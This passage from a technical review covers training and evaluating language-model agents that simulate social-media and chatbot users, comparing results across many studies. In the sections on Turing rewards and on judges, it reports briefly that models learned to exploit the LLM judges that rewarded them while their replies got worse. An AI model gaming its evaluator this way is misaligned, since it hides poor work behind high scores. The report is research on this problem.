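The researchers tested each part of the training on Qwen3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion weights. In the following table, response quality is the average of seven scores from 0 to 100 given by Gemini-3-Flash. Five scores compare the simulated comment with the real one on meaning, intent, emotion, stance and style, and the other two rate the simulated comment's naturalness and its consistency with the user's history. For platform traits, a language model inferred a new profile from the simulated behaviour, and the score measures how well this profile matches the original.

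| Training | Action accuracy | Target accuracy | Response quality | Platform traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.61 | 38.79 | 35.60 | 70.25 |
| None, but prompted to reason first | 47.31 | 35.90 | 33.92 | 68.81 |
| SFT on behaviour only | 49.23 | 40.30 | 39.70 | 70.34 |
| SFT with explanations | 53.61 | 46.64 | 43.37 | 75.79 |
| SFT with explanations, then DPO | 59.52 | 48.22 | 48.78 | 74.43 |

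SFT on behaviour alone had much the same effect as in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The comments improved by 4 points while action accuracy fell by 2. Adding explanations to the training data raised action accuracy by 4 points and target accuracy by 6. Asking the untrained model to reason first lowered every score, so the benefit came from training on the explanations rather than from the extra text. Both parts of the explanation contributed, since action accuracy fell back to 50.47 without the action decision and response quality fell to 38.77 without identity activation.

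DPO then raised action accuracy by almost 6 points and response quality by more than 5, but raised target accuracy by less than 2. The difference probably comes from the judge that chose the preferred responses. Its input included the user's type of action, to which it gave double weight, but not which post or comment the user had picked. DPO therefore trained the agent directly towards the right action but only indirectly towards the right target.

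The gain in response quality is harder to interpret, because the judge's criteria for the pairs also included naturalness, stance and consistency with the user's history. A model trained to score well with one language model on these criteria will probably also score well with another, whether or not its comments have become more realistic. The small fall in the score for platform traits, from 75.79 to 74.43, may be a side effect of this training or noise. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of test cases or margins of error for these scores, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence of a real change.

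### Comparison with larger prompted models

The same training helped a 27-billion-weight model more. Its action accuracy rose from 56.57 to 71.40 per cent, its target accuracy from 47.90 to 65.34 and its response quality from 44.26 to 59.68. It therefore scored higher than GPT-5.4, which received the same profiles, memories and threads but no training, and scored 66.12, 59.46 and 54.28. The trained 9-billion-weight model stayed below GPT-5.4 on all three measures, so training made up for only some of the difference in general ability. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the prompted models on these measures, but the comparison does not include the frontier models of late 2026, so a prompted model may since have caught up.

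The trained 27-billion-weight model led on 11 of the 12 individual measures. The exception was stance, where GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead (69.25 against 68.89). Among the response-quality measures, the trained model's largest lead over GPT-5.4 was in style (53.57 against 45.49). Both comparisons fit the earlier finding that models trained on platform records learn the form of users' comments more readily than the users' opinions, although training also raised the model's stance score by 19 points.

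Studies of other tasks also find that a small trained model sometimes beats a large prompted one. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a 7-billion-weight model trained on click logs that predicted shoppers' next actions better than prompted frontier models, and a 3-billion-weight model that only matched a frontier model on news recommendations. In a third example, models had to pick which of two tweets by the same brand had earned more likes. A 13-billion-weight model trained on like counts was right 76 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 62 per cent for GPT-4o given ten examples. The paper also repeats Loghmani's warning that models trained on engagement logs learn confounded correlations. For example, a tweet posted during a cup final may earn more likes because of the match, and a model may wrongly link them to the tweet's wording.

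Most of Zhang and colleagues' individual measures depend on a language model's judgement, so the researchers repeated the scoring with four other judges. The trained model came first with all four, by 3 to 8 points, but second place varied. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ranked their own responses second, which suggests that a judge's bias towards its own writing can change the ranking below first place.

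They also compared Gemini's scores with those of human evaluators on 150 cases, five from each of 30 users. The overall averages were close, 54.40 for people and 55.46 for Gemini, but this doesn't show that the two agreed on individual cases. If people gave two comments 80 and 20 points and Gemini gave them 20 and 80, the averages would still match. Gemini's average scores were also higher than people's on stance, by 4.2 points, and on emotion, by 3.6. These differences would not affect the ranking if they were the same for every model, but the comparison of averages doesn't show whether they were.

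### Whole comment threads

An agent that predicts individual actions well may still produce unrealistic conversations, because small errors can add up when agents respond to one another. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave several agents the beginning of a real thread and let them continue it.

They compared the results with the real threads on four measures. Reply reciprocity is the share of interacting pairs in which each person replied to the other. Stance deviation adds up the differences between the real and simulated shares of supporting, opposing and neutral comments. The other two measure how far attention is concentrated on a few people. One is the share of replies that went to the most-addressed user, and the other is the combined PageRank of the top five users. PageRank measures a user's influence, giving more weight to replies from influential users.

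| Measure | Real threads | Trained 27B model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply reciprocity | 0.043 | 0.121 | 0.182 |
| Stance deviation | 0 | 0.155 | 0.175 |
| Replies to the most-addressed user | 0.213 | 0.232 | 0.197 |
| PageRank of the top five users | 0.596 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

In real threads, people rarely reply to someone who has replied to them. Prompted models do this more often, and reciprocity for the other four prompted models the researchers tested ranged from 0.313 to 0.458. The trained model came closer to real threads than any of them, but its simulated users still replied back almost three times as often as real users did.

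The trained model's stance deviation was only slightly lower than GPT-5.4's. About 8 per cent of its comments would have to change stance to match the real shares (a deviation of 0.155), compared with about 9 per cent for GPT-5.4. On the two measures of concentration, the models were about equally far from the real threads. Averaged over all four measures, the trained model's error was 0.081 and GPT-5.4's was 0.099, and most of this difference came from reciprocity.

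The trained model had a clearer advantage in the thread about suspicious timing. In that thread, 83 per cent of the real comments were neutral, compared with 70 per cent of the trained model's and 44 per cent of GPT-5.4's. In direct comparisons of thread continuations, the trained model's version won 64 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4's won 34 per cent.

None of these comparisons includes the untrained 27-billion-weight Qwen model, so they can't show how much of the realism came from training. The researchers also didn't test the model after SFT alone, so the thread results don't isolate the effect of DPO.

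### Did the preference pairs make the difference?

Experiments on other platforms contradict any general rule that imitation teaches an agent to write and preference training teaches it to decide.

In *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model on 527 shopping sessions by 49 people. The model had to predict each next step exactly, including which button the shopper clicked or what text they typed. SFT raised its accuracy from 7.32 to 35.14 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct actions, then added only 4 more points. An untrained model has little information about how people move through a particular shop's pages, so imitation could improve its predictions much more here than in a choice between commenting, liking and reposting.

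Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, found almost the opposite of the social media pattern. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on 355,000 examples from a Chinese short-video platform to predict whether a user would like, share, favourite, dislike or comment on a video. Plain imitation raised average accuracy from 67.21 to 69.65 per cent and the average F1 score from 55.90 to 62.80, but lowered the BERTScore of the generated comments from 80.49 to 78.08. Further training with written reasoning lowered accuracy to 67.29 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning after that gave the best results for both actions (70.25) and comments (82.09).

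Two differences in the data may explain why imitation improved decisions on the video platform. Its logs record which video the user was shown, so the absence of a like is informative. The model also had to predict five yes-or-no actions for every video, whereas comments were optional, so long texts were less likely to dominate the loss. If so, recording which posts users were shown and giving decisions more weight in the loss might make SFT alone work better on X or Bluesky too.

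Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report repeating SFT with more weight on the action, which would directly test the effect of the loss balance. This test is especially important for Zhang and colleagues because their judge gave extra weight to the action during DPO. Some of the gain they attribute to preference training may come from that extra weight, which could also have been applied in SFT.

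More SFT might have helped as well. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in the shopping and video experiments, although low-rank adapters usually need a higher rate than full fine-tuning. With 20,061 tweets and 256 examples per update, ten passes through the data gave fewer than 800 small updates. The model may still have had much to learn from the real responses when DPO began, and DPO then used those responses again. Comparing DPO with continued SFT for the same number of updates would show whether the rejected responses helped.

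The improvement in Zhang and colleagues' design may also come from the judge's selection of better responses. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the agent on only the responses that the judge chose. If this agent did as well as the one trained with DPO, the benefit would come from better examples rather than from the comparison between good and bad ones. Researchers could also run DPO after SFT on behaviour only, to test whether DPO depends on the explanations, which the present results can't show.

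All of these tests would need to report how often the agents take each action. Wang, Lu and colleagues show why in a version of their model trained with rewards alone. Its accuracy was 24.72 per cent, more than three times that of the untrained model. But it never predicted that a shopper would end a session without buying, though shoppers in the test did so 40 times, and it correctly predicted only one of the 76 times they typed text. It had learned to click on almost everything, and the rise in accuracy concealed this. Huang and colleagues give no such breakdown. Zhang and colleagues report that their simulated users comment most, then repost, then like, but they don't compare these proportions with those of the real users.

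## Is the single recorded response the right target?

Researchers who fine-tune an agent on platform records treat what the user did as the right answer, and they measure action accuracy against the same record. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) objects that a person might have acted differently in the same situation. The user who answered the tram announcement with "lol no way this ever gets built" might have scrolled past it on a busier day, or liked someone else's joke about it.

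This objection draws on older theories in economics and psychology that treat a choice as partly random. The same person may order different dishes from the same menu on different visits, and some people change their answer when asked the same survey question twice. On this view, a recorded response is one draw from the distribution of responses that person would give if they could face the same situation many times. A faithful simulated user would reproduce that distribution, but the records show each situation only once.

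### What accuracy misses

Suppose a user in some situation replies with probability 0.5, likes the post with probability 0.3 and ignores it with probability 0.2. One model gives these probabilities, and another always replies. Wang, Chen and Wen measure a model's error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The first model's error is 0, and the second's is ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5.

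They define accuracy as how often the model's most probable action matches the recorded one. "Reply" is the most probable action in both models, so both have an expected accuracy of 50 per cent. If each model instead draws its action at random according to its probabilities, as in a simulation, the perfect model's expected accuracy is only 38 per cent (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

The next table adds a third model, which is close to the truth but gives "like" a slightly higher probability than "reply". The last column gives the average log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action.

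| Probabilities of reply, like, ignore | Total variation error | Accuracy of the top action | Accuracy of a random draw | Average log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 50% | 38% | 1.03 |
| 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.15 | 30% | 34.5% | 1.08 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | infinite |

Wang, Chen and Wen also show that accuracy on a single record can rank a bad model above a perfect one. If the user ignores the post, a model that is certain of "ignore" scores higher than the perfect model, although the first model's error is 0.8. Over many such records, the perfect model no longer scores lower, because it always ranks the most common action first. But the table shows that a model that is only nearly right can still score lower on average than a much worse one.

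Log-loss ranks all three models correctly with only one recorded response per situation. On average, no model can score better than the one with the true probabilities. The problem is therefore more the use of accuracy as a score than the reliance on a single record, at least for models whose probabilities researchers can read.

### Does training on one record make a model certain?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already minimises the log-loss, but Wang, Chen and Wen argue that it still teaches the model the wrong probabilities. The loss on a single training example keeps falling as the model's probability for the recorded action rises towards 1. They prove that if every situation occurs once in the training data, and the model can fit each one independently, ideal training gives every recorded action a probability of 1. The model's error is then 1 − p_j, where p_j is the real probability of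 the recorded action j. In the example, the error is 0.5 if the user replied, 0.7 if the user liked the post and 0.8 if the user ignored it, or 0.62 on average.

The error is larger when behaviour is harder to predict. Wang, Chen and Wen measure this with the normalised entropy of the K possible actions, which they call subjectivity:

s = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

Subjectivity, s, is 0 if the user always does the same thing and 1 if all actions are equally likely. It is 0.94 in the example, but 0.10 for a user who replies 98 per cent of the time and takes each of the other actions 1 per cent of the time. If the number of actions, K, is three or more, any model that is certain of one action has an error of at least (s log K − log 2) / log(K − 1). For the example this gives 0.49, just below the true minimum of 0.5. For very predictable users the formula gives a negative number,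 which sets no limit.

The proof assumes that the model can fit each situation independently. Suppose the records contain 1,000 users with similar histories who saw similar posts, of whom 500 replied, 300 liked the post and 200 ignored it. A model that memorises all 1,000 cases can give each recorded response a probability near 1, but one that can't tell the cases apart has to give them all the same probabilities. Its average loss is lowest, at 1.03, when these match the observed shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it gave "reply" 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, its loss would rise to 2.31. SFT can therefore recover the true distribution if the model generalises across similar cases. Wang, Chen and Wen acknowledge in their proof that repeated observations of one situation would have this effect.

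Whether a model memorises or generalises depends on its size, the number of passes through the data and how many similar cases the data contain. Researchers can detect memorisation by measuring the loss on held-out users, which starts to rise when the model's predictions become too confident.

The starting model matters too. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models matched distributions of answers less well than their pretrained versions on every task it tested, largely because they concentrated on too few answers. Its training method, designed to preserve the range of valid answers, did as well as or better than the pretrained models in 20 of 21 comparisons. This suggests that further training need not make a model overconfident, though these tests did not cover platform behaviour.

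### Pooling the answers of similar people

Wang, Chen and Wen propose a remedy called subjectivity-adaptive soft-label training, or SALT. A soft label is a set of probabilities that replaces the single recorded answer. SALT builds this label from what people did in similar cases with the same options. If five of a user's ten nearest neighbours replied, three liked the post and two ignored it, the label is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training then reduces the KL divergence between this label and the model's probabilities.

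SALT finds the neighbours by comparing embedding vectors for each person and situation, and pools all cases within a radius r. A small radius yields too few answers for a reliable count, while a large one mixes in people who behave differently. Up to constant factors, Wang, Chen and Wen bound the error from these two sources by

L · r + √(K_eff / (n · r^d))

L is how fast behaviour can change with distance, n is the number of cases with the same options, and d is the number of dimensions in which the vectors mainly vary. K_eff is the effective number of actions, (√p₁ + … + √p_K)². It is 1 for a user who always does the same thing and 2.9 in the example with three actions. The bound is lowest when the radius r is proportional to (K_eff / n)^(1/(d + 2)), so less predictable cases get a larger radius. The true probabilities are unknown, so SALT estimates K_eff from the model's current probabilities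 and rebuilds the labels every 30 training steps.

Their experiment used 28 dimensions (d = 28), so tripling K_eff widens the radius by only about 4 per cent. If the cases are evenly spread, this still brings in almost three times as many neighbours.

To test SALT, the researchers needed people's full distributions, so they built a dataset called SubjSim. They asked 193 Chinese-speaking participants 30 questions about themselves and 100 survey questions on topics such as which occupations they trust most. For each survey question, participants divided 10 to 20 "probability balls" among the options to show how likely they were to choose each one. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 85 per cent of the participants, using only the option to which each had given the most balls for each question. They then compared the model's probabilities with the remaining participants' full distributions.

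| Training | KL divergence | Total variation error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.280 | 0.575 |
| SFT | 1.287 | 0.395 |
| SFT, then DPO | 6.882 | 0.550 |
| Soft labels from everyone who answered the question | 0.388 | 0.307 |
| SALT | 0.288 | 0.272 |

SALT's KL divergence was 77.6 per cent lower than SFT's, but its total variation error was only 31 per cent lower. KL divergence is especially high when a model gives almost no probability to something people do. For example, the model that gave "reply" 0.98 and the other two actions 0.01 each has a KL divergence of 1.28 from the true probabilities. Much of SALT's gain therefore probably comes from making the model less certain. Pooling everyone's answers, without looking for similar people, achieved 90 per cent of SALT's reduction in KL divergence.

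This comparison also bears on whether SFT generalises. The SFT model could have learned from the same training data how often people chose each option, yet after five passes it did much worse than the model trained on those frequencies. It evidently became overconfident, as Wang, Chen and Wen predict. Stopping training when the held-out loss was lowest might have prevented much of the damage, and would be a fairer comparison for SALT.

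DPO did worst, even though it started from the SFT model. The researchers used the participant's top answer as the chosen response and the other options as rejected ones, so training lowered the probability of answers the person might well have given. They also set β to 0.07, which can make DPO greatly exaggerate small preferences. This result does not show how DPO would perform with model-written rejected responses.

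SALT outperformed SFT most on the least predictable third of the questions, where its KL divergence was 96.9 per cent lower. On the most predictable third, SFT had the lower total variation error, because pooling blurred answers that were already clear.

The test departs from the argument behind it because the training labels were each participant's most likely answer, not random draws from the person's distribution. If everyone had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three options, all the labels would show the first option, and pooling them could not recover the other two. SALT could succeed only because similar people had different most likely answers. Platform records would suit the method better in this respect because they contain what people actually did.

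SALT would be harder to apply to platform data than to SubjSim, in which all participants answered the same 100 survey questions. On X or Bluesky, few users in a dataset respond to the same post, so SALT would have to pool across posts. A post announcing a tram line and one cancelling it would probably have similar vectors but provoke opposite reactions. Wang, Chen and Wen warn that pooling can do harm when similar vectors do not mean similar behaviour. Their target distributions are also people's own estimates of what they would choose, which may differ from what they would do.

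### Rewarding the right mix of answers

Pooled labels can also hide the differences between people. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this by comparing real and simulated American survey answers within demographic groups, such as women or Republicans. A procedure that gave every respondent the overall distribution used no information about any group, yet its Jensen-Shannon divergence was only 0.007, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69.

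They therefore added a second measure, the correlation between how real and simulated groups depart from the overall distribution. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on group distributions gave a divergence of 0.0075 but a correlation of only 0.077, compared with 0.218 for the untrained model. The fine-tuned model had learned how Americans answer overall but little about how groups differ. SubjSim's scores do not separate these two abilities, though SALT's lead over pooling everyone suggests that SALT used some information about the person.

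Ma and colleagues' own method uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a program or judge scores each, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. The usual reward is 1 if the response matches the record and 0 otherwise. Like action accuracy, this reward favours the most common action.

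To correct for this, Ma and colleagues add a reward for matching the mix of answers real people give. When the answers have no natural order, the reward for choosing one is the share of real people in one of the respondent's groups who chose it, minus the share of simulated people in that group for whom the model recently chose it. If 30 per cent of Republicans choose an option but the model has recently chosen it for 45 per cent of simulated Republicans, choosing it again earns −0.15. The reward is zero when the shares match.

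| Training | Accuracy | Divergence | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for matching the record | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.301 |
| The same, plus a reward for the mix | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.329 |

The additional reward cut the divergence by 34.5 per cent without lowering accuracy, and by 14.6 per cent on questions that were not in the training data. The remaining divergence is nine times that of the model fine-tuned on distributions, probably in part because the reward for matching the recorded response still favours the most common answer. But the method adapts easily to platforms, where researchers can count how often different groups of users like, reply or repost. *MaD-RL* (2026) describes a similar reward for any text that a program can sort into categories, which could include the stance of a reply.

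### Training on stance and emotion

Counting identical responses works for likes and survey options, but hardly any two written replies are the same. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares what replies express instead of how they are worded. "Not a good start" and "bad idea" can express the same disagreement, but SFT treats the second as an error if the user wrote the first.

HumanLM learns to describe the user's state of mind as well as to write the reply. The descriptions cover six aspects: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communication. In some training prompts, the model describes one aspect, such as "doubts that the city will finish the tram line". In others, it reasons about the user's state and then writes a reply. GPT-5 mini compares several attempts with the real reply and scores each from 0 to 1. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

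Scoring attributes such as stance and emotion separately shows what the model needs to correct. If the judge scored only whole replies, a reply with the right stance and the wrong emotion could get the same score as one with the wrong stance and the right emotion. A judge that scores stance separately would also give "lol no way this ever gets cancelled" a low stance score, although the token-by-token loss hardly penalises it.

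Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on Humanual, their collection of 216,000 responses by 26,000 people. It contains comments on YouTube news videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit discussions of personal dilemmas, responses to political blogs on Medium, messages to chatbots and emails from Enron. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each simulated reply from 0 to 100 on how well it covered the main points of the real one, and deducted points for irrelevant or contradictory content. All models in the table have 8 billion weights.

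| Training | Whole reply, average of six datasets | Stance, Reddit dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 38.8 |
| SFT | 6.5 | 22.7 |
| SFT with written reasoning | 8.6 | 34.7 |
| GRPO on whole replies, with reasoning | 10.4 | 45.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 | 49.9 |

SFT made the model worse on both measures. Wu and colleagues found that the SFT model's replies imitated users' tone well but were too long and often took the opposite view. This fits Schwager and colleagues' finding that models learn form more readily than content from SFT. However, the comparison is biased towards the reward-trained models, because the judge used in testing applied the same kind of criteria as the one used in training. Even HumanLM's average score is low, so its replies missed most of what people wanted to express.

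The researchers also asked 111 people to respond to a Reddit post and then rate three simulated versions of their response. Participants rated HumanLM's version most similar in 41.4 per cent of cases, compared with 30.6 per cent for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9 per cent for GRPO on whole replies. These results support rewarding states separately, but the test did not include an SFT model.

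HumanLM also does not solve the problem that Wang, Chen and Wen describe. Suppose that 60 per cent of similar users doubt the tram line and 40 per cent welcome it, and the judge gives 1 for the right stance and 0 for the wrong one. A model that can't tell these users apart scores 0.6 on average by always expressing doubt, but only 0.52 by reproducing the real split. The reward therefore pushes a simulated population towards the majority view, even if each reply becomes more convincing. Wu and colleagues leave the diversity of simulated users to future work.

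### Rewards for passing as the user

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a reward that does not require the model to repeat what the user said. After SFT, their model writes four candidate replies. A judge with 397 billion weights sees the user's history, the real reply and one candidate, and gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the user's) to 7 (the candidate is). The reward is

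(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

An undecided judge gives a 4, which earns 0.5. With the cap at 5, a candidate gains nothing by seeming much more human than the real reply. The researchers added the cap because models in early experiments learned to exploit the judge in this way.

They compared this with a similarity reward adapted from Wu and colleagues, in which a judge scores how much of the real reply's content the candidate contains. The table shows how often people mistook the simulated reply for the real one. It includes the Reddit figures given earlier and adds results for this reward and for chats.

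| Training | Chats with an assistant | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49% | 41% |
| SFT, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| SFT, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, the results for the two rewards did not clearly differ. In chats, people chose the replies of the model trained with SFT alone over the real ones about 50 per cent of the time, as expected of a perfect imitation. The Turing reward raised this above 50 per cent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a simulated user should not seem more human than the person it simulates. The cap evidently did not prevent this completely.

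A model can also pass as the user while knowing little about what the user would say. When the researchers removed the user's history and left only a persona description, the judge found the replies about as human as before, but they were less similar to the real ones. The reward does not require the right mix of replies either, since a model could pass every time by writing the same plausible kind of comment.

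### When the judge rewards the wrong thing

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found that rewards from a judge can make a simulator much worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line in everyday conversations. In one design, a judge rewarded replies for matching the meaning of the real one and for including all its information. Another design rewarded the model's written reasoning according to how probable it made the real reply, and also trained the model directly on that reply. The next table gives the average log-probability of the real replies (closer to zero is better) and how often annotators preferred the simulated reply to the real one.

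| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Simulated reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Reasoning rewarded by the real reply's probability | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's reward clearly failed. The judge's scores rose throughout training while the replies became long, over-accommodating and full of unnecessary detail, more like an assistant's than a person's. There is only weak evidence that reasoning helped, because the small difference in preference between SFT and the last design comes from 100 test cases and two annotators.

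The two studies reached different conclusions about judges, and differences in their designs may explain why. Gandhi and colleagues' judge had only 3 billion weights, the same number as the model it trained, and its criteria required complete information, which encouraged long replies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a far larger judge, capped its reward and penalised replies whose length was far from that of the real one. In their tests, a reward based on the real reply's probability did worse than their two judge-based rewards. However, they used it without the direct training on the real reply that Gandhi and colleagues had included, and they scored the results with another judge. A reward from a judge can evidently help after SFT, provided that researchers check the model by having people evaluate it or by measuring the likelihood it assigns to real replies.

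Models can also learn about users' states without a judge's reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had Gemini describe what real chatbot users presumably thought of each answer they received. They then used SFT to train models to write such a description before writing the user's next message. For a 4-billion-weight model, this lowered perplexity on real messages to 3.65, from 4.05 with plain SFT. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

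However, the same model became slightly worse at predicting when a user would criticise the assistant (its F1 score fell from 72.1 to 69.3). The descriptions helped the model reproduce users' wording more than predict their decisions, much as SFT on behaviour alone did in the social media experiments.

### Choosing the action before the words

What a simulated user decides to do and how it words the message may need different training targets. *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in *UserIDA*, a simulator of chatbot users. A label specifies what the next message should do, such as supply information, correct the assistant or accept its answer. SFT teaches the model to follow the label. Reinforcement learning then rewards similarity to the real message in meaning and style, but ranks all candidates that don't follow the label below those that do.

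Reinforcement learning raised the share of generated messages that matched the label from 82.0 to 86.6 per cent and brought the messages slightly closer in meaning to the real ones. In this test the label came from the real user's next message, so the result shows how well the model follows an instruction, not whether it can predict what a user will do.

A separate model could estimate the probability of each action and stance, and researchers could check these estimates against single recorded responses using the log-loss. The simulator would draw an action and stance from these probabilities and pass them to a second model that writes the text. Münker and colleagues already divide the work this way for replies. If the first model correctly estimated that 60 per cent of users doubt the tram line, about 60 of 100 simulated replies would express doubt. The second model could then be rewarded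 for sounding like the user without also having to decide which side the user takes.

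## How should one test realism outside the training data?

Researchers usually test a fitted agent on records much like its training data. The users may be new, but the platform, months, topics and feed are the same. An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ from the training records in a stated way. Ideally they differ in only one way, since otherwise nobody can tell which difference lowered the score.

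### What to hold out and what to beat

| What changes | Hold out | Baseline to beat | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | every record of some users | the same agent with another user's history | log-loss of the recorded action |
| Period | everything after a date | each user's past action frequencies | log-loss by month after that date |
| Topic | every thread on the topic | the untrained model | stance of replies, shares of actions |
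| Community or language | the whole community | the untrained model | similarity in meaning, separately from style |
| Platform | a second platform | the untrained model and a model trained there | log-loss or action accuracy on both platforms |
| Platform rules | the treated groups of an experiment | a forecast of no change | error in the predicted effect |
| Length of run | whole weeks of activity | a different stretch of real activity | activity, thread length and stance, day by day |

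A baseline helps to interpret an agent's score. Chen and colleagues tested the prompted model Qwen3 235B on OmniBehavior, their benchmark of Kuaishou logs, giving it each user's own history, no history or another user's history. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a case in which the user acted than to one in which the user did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with none and 0.49 with another user's, so it was using information about the individual. If an agent does as well with another user's history as with the user's own, it has learned only how people respond in general.

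Holding out a topic requires removing related material as well as posts that contain its keyword. An agent trained on thousands of complaints about late buses can already predict a good deal about how people will react to a new tram line, so a strict test would exclude everything about public transport from the training data. Stance is a suitable measure because a user's style carries over to a new subject more easily than their opinions do.

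A score can also fall just because the new cases are harder to predict. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) separate this effect from that of the shift. They train one copy of a model on the original data and another, which they call an oracle, on the same amount of data from the target group. They then test both on the same new cases from that group. Because both copies face equally hard cases, the gap between their scores measures how much the shift lowers performance.

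Seegmiller and Preum applied this design to a million requests to chatbots, divided by month, by place and by type of user, such as early and late adopters. Across 192 combinations, the model trained on other data lost 73 per cent of its comparisons with the oracle. The design can also be used to test simulated users, although the 73 per cent figure doesn't apply to them, because these models answered requests rather than imitating the people who made them. They also measured how far each pair of datasets differed, using MAUVE, a score that is close to 0 for very different collections of text. It averaged 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between regions. Without such a measurement, one can't tell whether a model did well only because the test data hardly differed from the training data.

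### Change over time

To test an agent on a later period, researchers divide each user's timeline at a date. In *TWICE*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026) build profiles and memories of X users from the earlier part and predict posts from the later part. For each event, the agent can search only the user's posts from the preceding year. With a 14-billion-weight model, their method scored 0.728 for similarity to the real posts, and a version with no personal information scored 0.716. Because the gap is only 0.012, the higher score is much weaker evidence that the method captures how individuals change than it would seem alone.

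Chen and colleagues measured how quickly users' interests change. They sorted each user's interactions into categories and compared consecutive days. If a user watches football, cooking and news on Monday, and football and gaming on Tuesday, the two days share one category out of four, so the drift is 1 − ¼ = 0.75. Real users averaged 0.63 over three months. The synthetic users in LoCoMo, a dataset of invented long-term conversations, averaged 0.17.

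The synthetic users were far too constant, but nobody had fitted them to platform records, so the comparison does not show that fitted agents are too constant as well. It also sets a video feed, which brings up new subjects every day whatever the viewer prefers, against conversation, which tends to return to old ones. Daily drift is also different from lasting change, since someone who alternates between football and cooking has a drift of 1 every day and the same interests a year later.

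A test of lasting change in users' behaviour would compare months instead of days and plot the agent's loss against the time since its training data ended. An agent with a fixed profile should get steadily worse. If it doesn't, either the users were stable or the agent made little use of the profile.

### Long runs

When agents read one another's posts, small errors can accumulate. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 simulations of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, with 30 periods of real activity. Each simulation and each real period covered 30 days. Repeating the simulations and sampling many real periods shows how much a forum varies from month to month, and so how large a difference must be to matter. The confidence intervals for the numbers of users and new posts overlapped, but the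 simulated threads were longer and more toxic than the real ones.

Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of a match, because intervals from a few noisy runs overlap easily. Stating in advance how large a difference would be acceptable is better. Researchers can also run each simulation twice, once with agents reading the real thread so far and once with them reading only what other agents wrote. If only the first run is realistic, accumulated errors are the cause.

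### The cross-platform grid

A model trained on data from X may have learned how X's users behave or how people behave online in general. To find out which, researchers can train one model on each of two platforms and test both, along with the untrained model, on held-out users of each platform. The action accuracies in this example are invented.

| Model | Tested on X | Tested on Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
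| Untrained | 50% | 44% |
| Trained on X | 62% | 49% |
| Trained on Bluesky | 54% | 57% |

On X, the model trained on X scores 8 points higher than the model trained on Bluesky, which is evidence of platform-specific behaviour. The model trained on Bluesky also scores 4 points higher than the untrained model on X, which is evidence of transfer. Both comparisons are within a column, where all models face the same cases. Comparing scores along a row is misleading. The model trained on X scores 13 points lower on Bluesky than on X, but the untrained model also drops 6 points, so part of the fall comes from harder cases.

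The grid isolates the effect of the platform only if the datasets match in every other respect. BluePrint's Bluesky records concern Canadian politics in March 2025. Schwager and colleagues' English records from X end in August 2023 and come from a network around people who reply to US politicians. A grid made from these two datasets would mix the effect of the platform with those of country, topic and year. The training sets also need the same size, list of actions and prompt format.

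Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can overstate transfer, because the untrained model may score lower merely for getting the answer format wrong or acting too often. A stricter baseline is a model trained on records whose responses have been shuffled across prompts. It learns the format and the usual mix of actions, but not which users respond to which content.

*The Silicon Society Cookbook* covers one part of such a grid. Its models, fine-tuned on Bluesky records, scored better on average on SimBench, a benchmark of how well models predict human responses away from the platform. This improvement shows transfer, but testing whether the models learned anything particular to Bluesky would require a comparable model trained on data from elsewhere.

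### Leakage

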